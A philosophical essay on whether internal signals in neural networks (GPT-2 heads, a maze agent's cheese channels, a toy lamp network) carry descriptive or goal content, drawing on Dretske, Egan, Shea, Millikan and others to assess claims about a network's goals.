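Learning can also give a state its function directly. For example, an animal may learn to reach right when a light comes on, because the light indicates a peanut on that side. The reward strengthens this response because of what the light indicated. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of content on such cases, and it doesn't require learning to resemble natural selection. His theory is a better model for gradient descent, which changes a weight because of that weight's effect on the loss.

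To find out which readers matter in this sense, researchers could train a model like GPT-2 small from scratch while preventing every head's keys from reading what earlier heads wrote. If no head then learned to record the previous token, this would be evidence that reading through keys helps to explain why vectors like L4H11's exist. If one did, other readers must be enough to sustain such a vector. Either result would help identify the routes by which a signal is useful, but not how far along a route the receiver extends, because a reader affects training only through the model's final prediction.

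The relevant history may also change, as it may have for the planned rhymes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a trait can lose one function and gain another, so someone who uses history to choose the receiver has to decide which stage of training counts.

### A label for a purpose

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan denies that any natural relation is enough to determine content. Like Shea, she thinks the internal states are real. A theory of how a system works describes the mathematical function it computes, the structures and processes involved, and what those structures normally correlate with in the environment. For Egan, content belongs to an informal "gloss" that connects this theory with the ability we wanted to explain, such as seeing or grasping.

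Egan's best-known example is the internal state that makes a frog snap at a fly. We might say that it represents a fly when explaining the frog's place in its environment, or a small dark moving thing when explaining how the frog's visual mechanisms work. Egan adds that "fly" emphasises what produces the state, while "frog food" emphasises what follows from its use. This is close to the choice between focusing on the sender and on the receiver. By the same reasoning, we could call m a description when explaining how the lamp network detects disagreement, and an instruction when explaining how it controls the lamp.

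This doesn't make every label acceptable. Egan says that we could interpret a system's states as representing share prices only if they tracked those prices, which would require a causal connection. We must also be able to explain how the system uses the states to do what it does. So "m describes the wiring" is wrong for any purpose, because m doesn't vary with the wiring. Once we have chosen a content, the state can be in error. If the frog's state means "fly", it misrepresents whenever it occurs without a fly. Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* says that mental states have accuracy conditions "only relative to a pragmatically motivated gloss".

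A label can also fail to serve its purpose. People who call a feature a goal usually want to predict what the network will do in new circumstances. If we block the usual route to the outcome, and the network keeps trying that route when another is open, "goal" is a poor label by this standard.

Orlandi objects that even though we can't specify exactly what the toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that their content depends on our interests. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, but which it is depends on what it measures and where. Shagrir makes a related point in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* about a component with two inputs. Its output voltage is high if at least one input is high, and otherwise low. It computes OR if high voltage means "yes", and AND if low voltage means "yes".

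Shagrir imagines connecting this component to pressure sensors and an arm. In one arrangement, high voltages stand for pressure, and we need OR to explain how the arm moves. In the other, low voltages stand for pressure, and we need AND. The component and our purpose are the same in both, so something outside the component must determine which function we need. This is a good argument that our interests alone don't determine what the component computes. But it doesn't settle m's label, because m is connected to the sensors on one side and the switch on the other, and these connections support both "description" and "instruction".

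Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, question whether Egan can separate the states from their content so neatly, since researchers rely on content to identify the states. Interpretability research often works this way. For example, Mini and colleagues picked out the 11 cheese channels because those channels seemed to track the cheese. Our purpose can therefore affect which signal we study as well as what we call it.

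### No determinate class

Some signals may be indeterminate, meaning that they fit either label, description or instruction, and no further fact decides between them. A signal that is both is not indeterminate, because it has a definite truth condition and a definite satisfaction condition. The division might also not apply at all, as with a state that stays the same on every input and so distinguishes nothing.

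Reinforcement learning normally uses a representation to describe the current state and a separate reward function to evaluate it. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) suggest instead that description and evaluation arise together from a goal. They draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who argued that we group different objects under one concept because they serve the same purpose. For someone who wants to drink, various objects count as cups because they can all help quench thirst.

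They define a goal as a ranking of experience distributions, which give the probabilities of different sequences of actions and observations. Distributions ranked equally belong to the same "telic state". In a simplified example, you want to walk to the park and don't care which route you take, so all routes belong to one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes divide into those that pass your favourite café and those that don't.

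On this account, how an agent describes its options depends on its goal, but describing is still different from evaluating. Another walker who wants to avoid the café would divide the routes into the same two groups but rank them in the opposite order. A ranking therefore determines the groups, but the same groups are compatible with either ranking. A signal that showed only which group a route belonged to could be useful to both walkers, so it wouldn't be a goal by itself.

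The proposal still suggests why a signal might be indeterminate. If a network trains with only one ranking, it may not need to represent the groups separately from their order. The original maze network may be an example, since during training it only needed to locate the cheese in order to go there. But a signal with indeterminate content is different from one that fits both labels, and our experiments' failure to separate the labels isn't enough to conclude that the signal is indeterminate.

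### Claims about a network's goal

Suppose researchers claim that a feature is the network's goal. The view of content they accept determines what they need to specify and whether agreement across boundaries supports the claim.

| View of the label | What the claim has to specify | What agreement across cuts would show |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to a cut | The sender, signal and receiver | The label is the same in each of those frames |
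| Fixed by the system's functions (Shea) | The system and its task, but not a receiver | Little, unless the cuts also change the system or its task |
| Fixed by the producer's function (Neander) | The producer, along with some further account of goals | Nothing if only the receiver changes, because the theory ignores it |
| Fixed by history (Millikan) | The relevant training and the effects it selected | We may not need to know which receiver history selected |
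| Useful for a purpose (Egan) | The purpose | The label is useful for several purposes, but not that it is the only correct one |
| Indeterminate or inapplicable | Nothing would make the claim true as it stands | Some evidence against this view, if the tests could have disagreed |

Agreement between cuts is evidence only if the test could have given different results. For example, the content we found for m from the lamp network's payoff was bound to be the same under all four cuts. Cuts also overlap, so testing four of them is not the same as running four independent tests. Méloux and colleagues refer to a framework that requires several complementary criteria to support an explanation. Two different kinds of evidence may support a goal claim better than the same test repeated on many cuts.

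Requiring agreement across every boundary would be too strict. A relay that only copies cannot meet Ward's condition for goal content, so a single relay next to the signal would rule out any claim that the signal has goal content. A fairer standard would compare only receivers wide enough to include the behaviours that vary. The lamp network's m meets this standard.

Researchers can also report some of their evidence without choosing a boundary. Jiang uses only quantities that have the same value wherever the boundary lies. Similarly, editing channel 55 has the same effect on the agent's route whichever layers we call the receiver. But we can't tell a goal from a false belief by redirecting the agent, so we still need more evidence to call the channel a goal.

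Even a feature with goal content might not be "the network's goal". Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that an account of agency based on real internal representations should also require some coherence. An agent has to weigh its goals against one another in a fairly stable way, or its actions will undermine each other. The maze network's fairly predictable choices between the cheese and the top-right corner are some evidence of a stable trade-off. So if the cheese channels do carry goal content, they are better described as carrying one of the network's goals.
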